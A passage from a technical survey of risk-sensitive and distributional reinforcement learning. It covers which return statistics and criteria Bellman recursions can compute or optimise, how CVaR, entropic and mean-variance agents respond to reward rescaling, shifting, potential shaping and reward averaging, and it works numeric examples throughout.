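also contains the mean. The two together are closed, and so are the first K moments for any K. Without discounting, E[exp(−λG)] is closed by itself, since adding r to the return only multiplies it by exp(−λr). Products of the two kinds work as well:

E[(r + G′)·exp(−λ(r + G′))] = exp(−λr)·( r·E[exp(−λG′)] + E[G′·exp(−λG′)] )

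Marthe and colleagues show that, in general, without discounting, the expectations of Gᵏ·exp(−λG) for k from 0 to any limit L form a closed set.

Closed sets of expected utilities are all built from such products. Suppose a closed set consists of the expectations of finitely many functions. If the return from the next state is a sure amount x, then each function's value at r + x must be a weighted sum of all the functions' values at x, plus a constant. Shifting any of the functions by any amount therefore never leads outside a family with finitely many building blocks. Engert proved in 1970 that the building blocks of such a family are powers times exponentials. (The exponents may be complex numbers, which also allows sines and cosines.)

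Discounting rules out the exponentials. The family must also be closed under multiplying x by γ, which turns exp(−λx) into exp(−γλx), then exp(−γ²λx), and so on. No finite set contains all of these, so Rowland and colleagues conclude that only moments remain.

Therefore, no finite closed set of expected utilities includes the square root of the return or its shortfall below a fixed threshold. The theorem does not cover quantiles, because they are not expectations, but the overall median cannot be computed from the medians of later states alone. Suppose a process has a 40% chance of leading to a certain return of 4 and otherwise leads to a state whose median return is 10. If that state always gives 10, the overall median is 10. If it gives 10 with probability 60% and otherwise nothing, its median is still 10, but the overall median is 4. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that no finite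 set of additional statistics can make quantiles closed. It also shows that some statistics that are not expectations, such as the maximum and minimum return, are closed.

### How accurate the approximations are

For criteria outside the closed sets, the agent can use an approximate distribution, as long as it does not treat statistics as returns. Rowland and colleagues first tried storing expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median, and treating them as possible returns. The variance of the learned distribution shrank towards zero. They fixed this by constructing, before each update, a distribution whose expectiles match the stored ones. With 11 expectiles, the corrected agent had a higher average score on 57 Atari games than an agent with 200 quantiles, though they trained each agent only three times.

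Marthe and colleagues bound the error of the quantile method when there is no discounting. They measure this error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. If a process has H steps, each reward lies in a range of width Δ, and the agent stores N quantiles, the distance between the true and approximate distributions is at most H²Δ/(2N). The error in an expected utility is at most this distance times the steepest slope of the utility function, and the error in CVaR at level α is at most this distance times 1/α.

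They tested the bounds on a chain of 70 steps, each of which pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 1,000 quantiles, the bound on the distance is 70²/2,000 = 2.45, which they report was about twice the actual error. The errors in CVaR at α = 0.1 and α = 0.25 grew with the square of the number of steps, as the theory predicts, although they rescaled the bound by a factor of 5 to compare the curves. The CVaR bound is a weak guarantee here, because at α = 0.1 it allows an error of 24.5 when the CVaR itself is about 27.7.

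### The theorem on optimisation

To study optimisation, Marthe and colleagues consider an ideal planner that knows the model and stores every distribution exactly. It works backwards from the last step. In each state it picks the action whose return distribution scores highest under the criterion, then uses that distribution to evaluate earlier states. They ask which criteria this planner optimises in every process. If it cannot optimise a criterion even with complete distributions, they argue, no Bellman recursion can.

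The criterion must pass two tests, each of which comes from one operation in the distributional Bellman equation.

Planning requires independence because the return distribution at a state is a mixture of the distributions from its possible next states. Suppose chance leads either to a state where the agent chooses between distributions A and B, or to a state with a fixed distribution C. The planner compares A with B alone. If the criterion ranks A above B, but ranks the mixture of B and C above the mixture of A and C, the planner chooses A when B is better for the whole problem. CVaR fails this way in the two-step problem where heads pays 20.

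The translation requirement comes from adding the reward. Suppose the agent receives a sure reward c and then chooses between A and B. The planner again compares A and B without counting c, so it chooses wrongly if adding c to every outcome reverses the preference. This can happen with square-root utility, because the agent becomes more willing to take risks as its total grows.

| Criterion | Independence | Translation |
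|---|---|---|
| Expected return | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes |
| Square-root utility | yes | no |
| Probability of reaching a fixed target | yes | no |
| CVaR, for α below 1 | no | yes |
| Quantile | no | yes |
| Mean-variance | no | yes |

The rest of the proof shows that no other continuous criterion passes both tests. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a continuous criterion that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the expectation of some utility function f. Now let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of a fair coin flip between 0 and h. Translation requires the certainty equivalent to rise by exactly x when both outcomes rise by x:

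½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x

Differentiating once with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again gives

¼f″(x) = φ″(0)·f′(x)

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every x, so the agent has constant absolute risk aversion and f is linear or exponential. The Howard–Matheson recursion already optimises both without storing distributions. An ordinary planner can therefore exactly optimise every continuous criterion that a distributional planner can. Marthe and colleagues suggest that learning the distribution has other practical benefits, such as more stable training of neural networks.

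For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², their paper gives the exponential criterion as μ + λσ², but it should be μ + λσ²/2. Their λ has the opposite sign to the one used here.

The theorem assumes a finite number of steps, no discounting and a criterion that is continuous in the Wasserstein distance. Continuity matters because planning can also optimise the worst possible return, which is neither a linear nor an exponential utility. The planner can choose the action with the best worst case in each state, and that choice stays optimal after mixing distributions or adding a reward. This criterion falls outside the theorem because it isn't continuous, since a tiny change in the distribution can greatly change the worst case.

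With discounting, the ranking must stay the same when returns are multiplied by γ, as well as when a constant is added to them. Exponential utility doesn't meet this condition, because multiplying the returns by γ has the same effect as lowering λ. Expected return is the only continuous criterion that does.

### Choosing each action by its CVaR

Many risk-sensitive agents learn a return distribution for each action and take the one with the highest CVaR. They use the same rule to choose the next action a′ when they update the distributions. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) showed that such an agent can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

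This happens in a small example with α = 0.5. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent receives a reward of 40 and the process ends. If it lands tails, the agent chooses among three options.

| Option after tails | Mean | CVaR of its total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two coins in a row, each paying 12 or 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| One coin paying 30 or 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy agent picks the two coins because their total has the highest CVaR. Under static CVaR, the single coin is best because the agent should be risk-neutral after tails, as in the earlier two-step problem. Under nested CVaR, the sure 5 is best. The greedy rule updates with the whole distribution, unlike nested CVaR, which keeps only a certainty equivalent at each step.

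Lim and Malik proposed choosing actions with the help of an added variable that tracks the reward received so far. According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), the best static policy is a fixed point of their update, but the update's behaviour is generally unknown when the current policy isn't optimal. Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that the method uses the variable to choose actions but learns only one distribution per state and action. The true distribution also depends on the variable, because the agent's later choices do.

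*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) instead learns a separate value for each threshold on a grid. It updates the values for all thresholds after every transition, so the agent does not have to revisit each state and action at every threshold.

### Adding the stock to the state

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine distributional planning with a state that includes an extra number c, called the stock. The stock starts at a value the designer chooses and becomes (c + r)/γ after a reward r. It is the remaining threshold from CVaR planning with its sign reversed. For each pair of state and stock, the planner picks the action whose distribution of c + G scores highest.

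Without discounting, the stock makes the translation condition unnecessary, because the planner compares final totals, which already include past reward. In a process with finitely many steps, it can therefore optimise expected utility for any utility function, including the square root. Independence is still necessary, so the planner can't maximise CVaR directly and must use the search over thresholds.

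On the enlarged state, the distributional planner can also optimise some criteria that are not expected utilities. One scores a policy 1 if its total is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, so any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable. No reward function on the enlarged state can express this criterion. For expected utilities, an ordinary planner on the enlarged state usually works too, with the change in utility as its reward. Even then, the distributions let a designer evaluate one policy under many criteria without retraining.

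Discounting brings back a restriction. Because the stock is divided by γ at every step, the planner at step t is comparing totals that are γ^(−t) times the original ones. Its ranking of distributions must not depend on this change of scale. For a utility function f, this requires a constant k, below 1 when γ is below 1, such that for all x

f(γx) = k·f(x) + (1 − k)·f(0)

Exponential utility fails here too. Other researchers have stored the power of γ alongside the accumulated reward, and Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that doing so removes the restriction.

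If a discounted process can continue forever, the guarantee also requires the criterion to be Lipschitz. For an expected utility, this means that the slope of f is bounded. The table shows the results for several utilities of x = c + G. "Fails" means that the planner can go wrong in at least one process.

| Utility of x | Finite steps, γ = 1 | Finite steps, γ below 1 | Endless, γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
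| x, −\|x\| or min(x, 0) | works | works | works |
| −x² | works | works | unproved |
| 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 | works | works | fails |
| −exp(−λx) | works | fails | fails |

The failure in the third row comes from endless delay. Suppose the agent starts with a stock of 0 and can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive no reward for that step. Any positive return has a utility of 1, however late it arrives. If the planner's estimates assume that the agent will take the reward at the next step, waiting once has the same utility as taking it now. If the planner breaks this tie in favour of waiting, the resulting policy waits forever and never receives the reward.

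Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary or only sufficient. They prove that any criterion that meets it and is unaffected by mixing must be an expected utility. If the condition can be weakened, the planner might be able to optimise other criteria in endless discounted processes. It is also unknown whether an optimal return distribution always exists in such processes. The planner's distributions may never converge, because it can keep switching between tied policies, but their scores converge to the best possible value.

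They also built a neural-network agent on these principles and tested it on small grids. In one test, the designer set a target return by setting the initial stock to minus that amount, and the agent minimised the expected distance from the target. It averaged 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for a target of −8. In another test, with γ = ½, it produced smaller returns by waiting longer before collecting a reward.

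For CVaR, the same trained agent went to a safe exit when α was small and chose a risky one more often as α increased. But it sometimes finished with a return of zero, a poor result at every α. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors in choosing the initial stock, which could make all actions look equally good. The agent then moved at random while division by γ made its negative stock more negative at every step, until the rewards it could still collect were too small to make up the shortfall.

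## Rescaling and shifting rewards under each criterion

Discounting caused problems for the distributional planner because it multiplies later returns by a constant. Measuring rewards in pence instead of pounds likewise multiplies every return by 100. This doesn't change how policies rank by expected return, but under some risk-sensitive criteria it changes the agent's attitude to risk.

### Two properties

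Write ρ(G) for the score that a criterion gives to a return G. Two properties decide which changes are harmless:

translation invariance: ρ(G + b) = ρ(G) + b, for any constant b

positive homogeneity: ρ(cG) = c·ρ(G), for any c above 0

If adding the same constant to every return raises every policy's score by the same amount, the shift leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged. Rescaling also preserves the ranking if multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every score by c.

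Most of the criteria covered so far are translation-invariant, as Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, but only some are positively homogeneous.

### Criteria that depend on the unit of reward

For the entropic criterion, multiplying the return by c gives

−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λcG)] = c · { −(1/(cλ)) log E[exp(−cλG)] }

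The braces contain the entropic value of G with cλ in place of λ. Rescaling the rewards by c therefore has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying λ by c. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) call this property positive quasi-homogeneity in *RASR*. It is why λ became γλ in the earlier recursion for discounted returns.

At λ = 0.1, the coin flip between 11 and 0 is worth 4.06, so the agent takes the sure 5. If the designer divides all the rewards by 10 but leaves λ unchanged, the sure option is worth 0.5 and the flip between 1.1 and 0 is worth 0.535, so the agent takes the flip. To keep the original behaviour, the designer must also raise λ to 1. Scaling the rewards up without lowering λ makes the agent more risk-averse. If the designer converts the rewards from pounds to pence but keeps λ at 0.1, the agent will take a sure 7p over the flip between £11 and nothing.

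A small change of scale often leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For processes with a fixed number of steps, *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* proves that the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of λ. The coin problem has one such value, at about 0.033. An agent with λ = 0.1 therefore still takes the sure 5 if the designer halves the rewards, and switches only if they are divided by more than about 3.

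The same paper says the dependence on scale is a problem in finance, where people use different currencies, but a milder one in reinforcement learning, where designers usually normalise rewards. However, normalising changes the agent's attitude to risk unless the designer adjusts λ. If the coin's rewards are divided by their maximum of 11, a λ of 0.1 is equivalent to about 0.009 on the original scale, so the agent gambles. If an algorithm normalises by a running estimate of the rewards' spread, the agent's risk aversion will change with the estimate.

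The mean-variance criterion behaves in the same way:

E[cG] − β·Var(cG) = c · { E[G] − cβ·Var(G) }

With β = 0.05, the flip scores 3.99 and loses to the sure 5. After division by 10 it scores 0.535 and beats 0.5.

Both parameters have units. The exponent λG must be a pure number, so λ is measured per unit of reward. Variance is in squared units of reward, so β must also be measured per unit of reward. Smith and Chapman describe the coefficient on the variance as the price someone will pay to reduce it, and like other prices it changes with the currency. A λ of 0.1 per pound is 0.001 per penny. The product of λ and the range of possible returns has no unit, so changing the currency doesn't affect it.

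### Criteria that do not

Unlike the entropic and mean-variance criteria, CVaR ranks options the same way when every return is multiplied by a positive constant c. The order of the returns doesn't change, so the worst α-fraction consists of the same outcomes, and their mean is multiplied by c. At α = 0.9, the flip has a CVaR of 4.89 and the sure option has a CVaR of 5. Dividing the returns by 10 changes these values to 0.489 and 0.5, so the agent takes the sure option in both cases. A planner that searches over a grid of thresholds must rescale the grid, but α is a dimensionless fraction and needs no adjustment.

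For c > 0, the standard deviation of cG is c times that of G, so the mean-standard-deviation criterion is also positively homogeneous. Applying any increasing transformation to the complete return, including positive rescaling and shifting, transforms its quantiles in the same way.

Positive homogeneity is one of the four conditions that Philippe Artzner and colleagues set in 1999 for a coherent risk measure. Mortensen and Talebi note that CVaR meets all four, while the entropic criterion is not positively homogeneous. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) explains that doubling a position doubles its risk under a coherent measure, and that critics object to this requirement because risk may grow faster than the position.

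The dispute arises because multiplying rewards by a constant can represent either a change of unit or larger stakes. If only the unit has changed, the agent should behave as before. But if the prizes really are a million times larger, many people would want it to be more careful. A CVaR agent with α = 0.95 prefers a coin flip for £11 to a sure £5, and also prefers a flip for £11 million to a sure £5 million. An exponential agent with λ = 0.02 per pound takes the first flip and refuses the second, but it is too cautious, valuing the £11 million flip at about £35. A change of unit and a change in stakes are algebraically identical, so the designer has to determine which one applies.

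One criterion keeps much of the convenience of exponential utility without the dependence on scale. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) chooses λ afresh for each return:

EVaR_α(G) = max over λ above 0 of { −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λG)] + (1/λ) log α }

Multiplying the rewards by c divides the best λ by c and multiplies the maximum by c. At α = 0.9, the flip has a value of 3.02 and a best λ of about 0.088. Dividing the rewards by 10 changes these to 0.302 and 0.88. EVaR is never above CVaR at the same α, so it is more cautious.

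*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) prefers EVaR to the entropic criterion because λ is hard to interpret and to relate to the levels used for quantiles and CVaR. An optimal policy for EVaR is also optimal for the entropic criterion at some λ, so a planner can solve the entropic problem for many values of λ and pick the policy with the highest EVaR. Unlike with CVaR, the agent doesn't need to track its past reward. But like CVaR, EVaR is time-inconsistent, so an agent that replans halfway may choose a different λ and abandon its original plan.

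Unlike exponential utility, square-root utility ranks policies the same way when returns are multiplied by a positive constant c, since √(cG) = √c·√G. Adding a constant to the return, which doesn't affect the ranking under exponential utility, can change it under square-root utility, as the example of the agent that became bolder after collecting 10 showed. Among smooth increasing utilities, only linear utility preserves the ranking under both changes, because no other has both constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion.

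### Scale and temperature

Some agents earn a bonus for acting randomly, which encourages them to explore. Their objective is the expected sum of r + τH, where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in the current state (a measure of how random it is) and τ is a weight called the temperature. If the designer multiplies the rewards by c, then

cr + τH = c · { r + (τ/c)·H }

so larger rewards act like a lower temperature. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, a widely used algorithm of this kind, point out that one can always absorb the temperature into the reward by dividing the reward by it.

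For a single choice, the best policy picks each option with probability proportional to exp(mean reward/τ). At τ = 1, the agent picks the flip, with its mean of 5.5, over the sure 5 about 62% of the time. Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers this to 51%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99%. The scale changes how random the agent's choices are, but the agent stays neutral about the spread of the coin's payments. A later section covers a related objective that does favour risk.

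Differences in the scale of the reward don't change which policy is optimal under expected return. They do affect the behaviour of the demonstrator modelled in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), because it also receives an entropy bonus. Gleave and Toyer are therefore wrong to write that such differences never change the optimal policy and that one may ignore them.

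Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, explain that a fixed temperature is hard to choose without knowing the scale of the rewards. Soft actor-critic therefore usually adjusts the temperature during training until the policy reaches a target entropy. With a fixed target, multiplying the rewards by 10 should eventually multiply the temperature by 10 and lead to the same policy, though training may go differently.

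The table shows which changes preserve the ranking of policies. The last column gives the parameter that restores the original ranking after the designer multiplies the rewards by c.

| Criterion | Multiply every reward by c | Add the same constant to every return | Parameter after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | same ranking | same ranking | none |
| Entropic criterion | can change | same ranking | λ/c |
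| Mean-variance | can change | same ranking | β/c |
| Mean-standard-deviation | same ranking | same ranking | unchanged |
| CVaR | same ranking | same ranking | unchanged |
| Quantile | same ranking | same ranking | unchanged |
| EVaR | same ranking | same ranking | unchanged |
| Square-root utility | same ranking | can change | none |
| Expected return with entropy bonus | can change | same ranking | cτ |

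### Adding a constant to every step

Adding b to the reward at every step adds bH to every return if the process always lasts H steps and γ is 1, and b/(1 − γ) if the process never ends and γ is below 1. In both cases the amount is the same for every return, so the third column of the table applies.

Adding a constant to every reward can make learning harder even when it doesn't change the optimal policy. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are about 101, 99 and 100. An agent has to learn the common offset of 100 separately for each state, and small errors in it can hide the differences between the states' values. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from every reward changes the values to about 1, −1 and 0. When Naik and colleagues shifted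 the rewards of a problem, standard methods performed much worse, while methods that subtracted a running estimate of the average reward were unaffected.

When an agent's value estimates start at zero, the sign of the constant added to the rewards affects how much it explores. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that a positive constant makes the initial estimates too low, which encourages the agent to repeat actions it has already tried. A negative constant makes them too high, which encourages it to explore.

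If the policy affects how long an episode lasts, adding a constant b to every reward can change the best policy even under expected return, because the return of an N-step episode rises by bN. In a test from *DERAIL* (2020), the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode early. It should keep moving if every reward is 1 but end the episode at once if every reward is −1, so adding 2 to every reward in the second case reverses the best policy.

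This causes failures in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studied agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. When the learned rewards were always positive, the agents failed every task and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well if finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. If there were other ways to end it, episodes were short but the agents succeeded less often.

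Adding a constant to every step's reward can also turn uncertainty about an episode's length into uncertainty about its return. Suppose two delivery routes each give a certain return of 5. One always takes two steps, while the other takes one or three with equal probability. The routes score equally under every criterion in the table without an entropy bonus. If the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, the first route returns 7 and the second returns 6 or 8. Their expected returns are still equal, but a risk-averse agent now prefers the first route and a risk-seeking agent prefers the second.

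With discounting, the designer can avoid these effects by treating the constant as if it continued forever after the episode ends. The final step then receives b/(1 − γ) instead of b, and every return rises by the same amount. This is a special case of potential shaping, the subject of the next section, with the same potential in every state except the terminal ones. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the large amount added at the final step can still mislead an agent during training, by pushing it towards or away from all terminal states.

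An entropy bonus can act like an unintended constant added to each reward. Yu and colleagues built a chain of five positions in which each step gives a reward of −0.05 and the episode ends at the last position. At a temperature of 0.2, an agent that acts at random earns a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gains about 0.09 per step overall and has no reason to finish. With the temperature fixed, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress. It succeeded when it could adjust the temperature, but took longer than two variants, one that subtracted the average bonus and one that left the bonus out of its value estimates. All three methods learned the task in a version of the chain that never ended. Yu and colleagues also found that a simulated walking robot did the splits and stayed there, which prolonged the episode and increased its total bonus.

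### When nothing is random

If the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, each deterministic policy produces the same return in every episode. All the criteria in the table, except the one with an entropy bonus, then rank these policies by that return. Under these criteria, a policy that randomises can't score higher than the best deterministic one, so they agree on a best policy at any reward scale and for any values of λ, β and α. A random starting state is enough to break this agreement, because a mean-variance agent may give up reward after a lucky start to reduce the variance.

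A designer who tests a risk-averse agent in a deterministic simulator will therefore see the right behaviour even if λ is wrong by a factor of 100. The error will appear only when the agent's choices have random outcomes.

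## Potential shaping and averaging of rewards under each criterion

When an agent would rarely reach its goal by chance, designers often add rewards for progress, but these can backfire. If a robot earns 1 for each step towards its charger and nothing for a step away, it can collect more by going back and forth than by arriving. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that lacked a particular form, now called potential shaping. They proved that rewards with that form never change the optimal policies under expected return.

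Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 1 with each step a robot takes towards its charger, shaping adds 1 to the reward for a step towards the charger and subtracts 1 from the reward for a step away, so the two cancel.

### Potentials cancel along a trajectory

Suppose a trajectory visits the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

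[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. The last state's term is zero if s_T is a terminal state with a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the process never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀).

For example, suppose γ is 1 and the starting state has a potential of 2. A route through a hall with potential 7 has extra rewards of 5 and −7, while a route through a cellar with potential −40 has extra rewards of −42 and 40. Both pairs add up to −2. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

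If the last state has a nonzero potential, the shaped return also depends on where the trajectory ends, which the policy can influence. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. The same problem can arise when a time limit cuts an episode short.

Later work lets the potential depend on the time step or the action. Time dependence preserves the cancellation, but with action-dependent potentials the extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The agent must then remove the potential's effect from its learned values before it chooses an action, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes.

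### Which changes leave a risk-neutral agent alone

Potential shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the mean of Φ(s₀). Policies cannot affect the starting state, so their whole ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other additive change is certain to preserve the optimal policies. Jenner and colleagues showed that this remains true when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

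A designer who knows the transition probabilities can also change the rewards for different next states while keeping their mean for each state and action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study this change, called reward redistribution, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the coin flip for 11 or 0 leads to one state on heads and another on tails, the designer could set the reward to 5.5 for both, or to 1,011 for heads and −1,000 for tails. All three versions have a mean of 5.5, and the Bellman equation for expected return uses only the mean.

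Unlike potential shaping, redistribution depends on the odds. If the chance of heads rises to 51%, the original flip has a mean of 5.61, but the redistributed version, with rewards of 1,011 and −1,000, has a mean of 25.61. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities for a state and action change, a redistributed reward can have any mean there.

Under expected return, two rewards rank all policies in a given environment the same way exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

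Preserving only the optimal policies leaves still more room. The designer may choose any function Ψ of states as the new value function, and then any rewards r₂ that satisfy

E[r₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Skalse and colleagues show that these are the only changes that keep the same set of optimal policies. Since the flip is optimal under expected return, the designer could cut the sure payment from 5 to −1,000. A risk-averse agent would no longer have a safe option worth taking.

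### Shaping and the uniqueness of utility

A vNM utility is unique up to positive affine transformation, and a similar result holds for rewards when the return is the utility of a trajectory. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant a multiplies the return by a, and potential shaping that gives every possible starting state the potential −b adds b to the return. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other changes preserve all preferences between lotteries over trajectories, except changes to rewards the agent can never receive.

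Redistribution, and shaping with different potentials for different starting states, fail this stricter test but still preserve the ranking of policies by expected return, because the policies in one environment can produce only some of the possible lotteries. If the designer gives a reward of 5.5 for both heads and tails, a flip that is certain to land tails is worth more than a sure reward of 5, whereas before it was worth 0. But no policy can make the coin certain to land tails, so comparing the policies' expected returns never involves that lottery.

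### Risk-sensitive agents with a fixed start

If the process always starts in the same state, potential shaping shifts every return by the same amount, even when later events are random, because the potentials cancel on each trajectory and not just on average. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies under every translation-invariant criterion, including the entropic and mean-variance criteria, CVaR, EVaR and quantiles. Square-root utility is not translation-invariant, so shaping can change how it ranks policies.

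A CVaR planner that stores a remaining threshold must account for shaping, which lowers the threshold in state s by Φ(s) relative to the original reward. Large potentials can therefore push the threshold outside a grid that was wide enough for the original reward.

Under nested risk, the argument works at each step. Write ρ for any translation-invariant criterion, applied to the random next state, and let V be the value function under the original reward:

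V(s) = max over a of ρ[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For the shaped reward, try V(s) − Φ(s) as the value function. The value of an action is then

ρ[r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = ρ[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − Φ(s)

The potential of the next state cancels inside the brackets. The agent knows its current state, so Φ(s) is a constant, and we can move it outside by translation invariance. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in s, so the agent's choice doesn't change.

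Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, found the same shift of −Φ(s) for agents that receive an entropy bonus. They add that no other change of reward leaves such an agent's optimal policy unchanged, but Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution also does so when rewards depend on the next state.

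### Random starting states

When the starting state varies, shaping can shift some returns more than others. Suppose the process starts with equal probability in state A, where the agent chooses between the sure 5 and the flip, or in state B, where the return is 3. The designer sets Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −17, which raises the return from B to 20 and leaves returns from A unchanged.

| Criterion | Original: sure 5 in A | Original: flip in A | Shaped: sure 5 in A | Shaped: flip in A |
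|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 4.25 | 12.5 | 12.75 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.52 | 9.92 | 9.14 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Mean-variance, β = 0.02 | 3.98 | 3.92 | 11.38 | 11.40 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Shaping makes the CVaR agent switch to the flip. With the original reward, if the agent plans to flip, the worst half of its returns consists of losing flips and some of the 3s from B, so CVaR counts the losing flips but not the winning ones. After shaping, the outcomes in A make up the whole worst half, so the agent is risk-neutral there, as in the earlier two-step problem. The mean-variance agent also switches to the flip, and the agent that maximises the median goes from indifference to preferring it.

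The agent with the entropic criterion keeps its choice. Write μ(s) for the probability of starting in s. After shaping, the quantity that a risk-averse agent minimises is

Σ μ(s) · exp(λΦ(s)) · E[exp(−λG) | start in s]

Shaping only multiplies each starting state's term in the sum by a positive weight, so a policy that makes every term as small as possible still minimises the sum. The set of optimal policies is therefore unchanged. The same reasoning holds for a risk-seeking agent, which maximises the sum.

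Shaping can change the ranking of other policies, because the weights affect how a loss from one start compares with a gain from another. Suppose the agent can also turn down the payment in B and get nothing. At λ = 0.1, taking the flip in A and the payment in B is worth 3.52, while taking the sure 5 in A and nothing in B is worth 2.19. After the same shaping, the first policy is worth 9.14 and the second 9.30.

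The entropic criterion has this protection because it is time-consistent. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic criterion and its limits, the expected return and the worst possible return, are time-consistent and also assign a value that depends only on the distribution of outcomes.

For the other translation-invariant criteria, the simplest fix is to give all possible starting states the same potential. The designer can instead add Φ(s₀) to the agent's reward at the start of each episode, which cancels the shift exactly.

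A third possibility is to evaluate the agent from each starting state separately, because shaping shifts all the returns from one start equally. This objective differs from CVaR over all starts together. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) studies the same distinction for single decisions, and gives an example where the policy with the best CVaR before the context is known is not the best in every context.

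Nesting CVaR over the starting states solves only part of the problem. A policy that is best from every start remains optimal after shaping, but other policies may become optimal too, because improvements outside the tail don't change CVaR. If Φ(B) were 13, the shaped return from B would be −10, and starts in B would make up the entire worst half of outcomes. A nested agent with α = 0.5 would then be indifferent between the two options in A.

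### Averaging the reward over next states

Redistributing rewards can change a risk-averse agent's behaviour even when the start state is fixed. If the designer replaces the coin flip's payments of 11 and 0 with their mean, the flip's expected return stays at 5.5, but its entropic value at λ = 0.1 rises from 4.06 to 5.5 and its CVaR at α = 0.5 rises from 0 to 5.5. An agent that maximises either of these two risk-averse values therefore switches from the sure 5 to the flip.

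Together, shaping and averaging can remove every trace of risk from the optimal risk-neutral policy. Let v be the optimal value function under expected return and use it as the potential. Averaging the shaped reward over next states gives

E[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)] − v(s)

By the Bellman equation, this reward is zero for every action that maximizes expected return and negative for every other action. In the coin problem, the flip now earns 0 and the sure option earns −0.5. The optimal risk-neutral policy returns 0 on every trajectory, and no trajectory can return more. That policy is therefore also optimal under CVaR at any α, the entropic criterion at any λ and the mean-variance criterion at any β.

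All policies have the same ranking by expected return under this new reward as under the original. A designer who checked only that ranking would not notice that no amount of risk aversion would make the agent refuse the gamble.

Averaging can also create spread in the total reward. Suppose a coin flip gives a reward of 11 on heads and 0 on tails, and the next step gives 0 after heads and 11 after tails. The total is always 11. If the designer replaces the first reward with its average, 5.5, the total becomes 5.5 after heads and 16.5 after tails. A risk-averse agent would now avoid a plan that originally had no risk.

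### Enlarging the state to keep the distribution

Many algorithms require a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so their users first average the reward over the next state. Ma and Yu call this reward simplification and point out that Q-learning does it implicitly. To show how it hides risk, they use the example of a shop that has room for two items and sells them for 8 each. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item. If the shelf is empty and the shop orders two items, its reward is −8, 0 or 8, depending on demand. Simplification replaces these rewards with their average, 0, so the order looks riskless.

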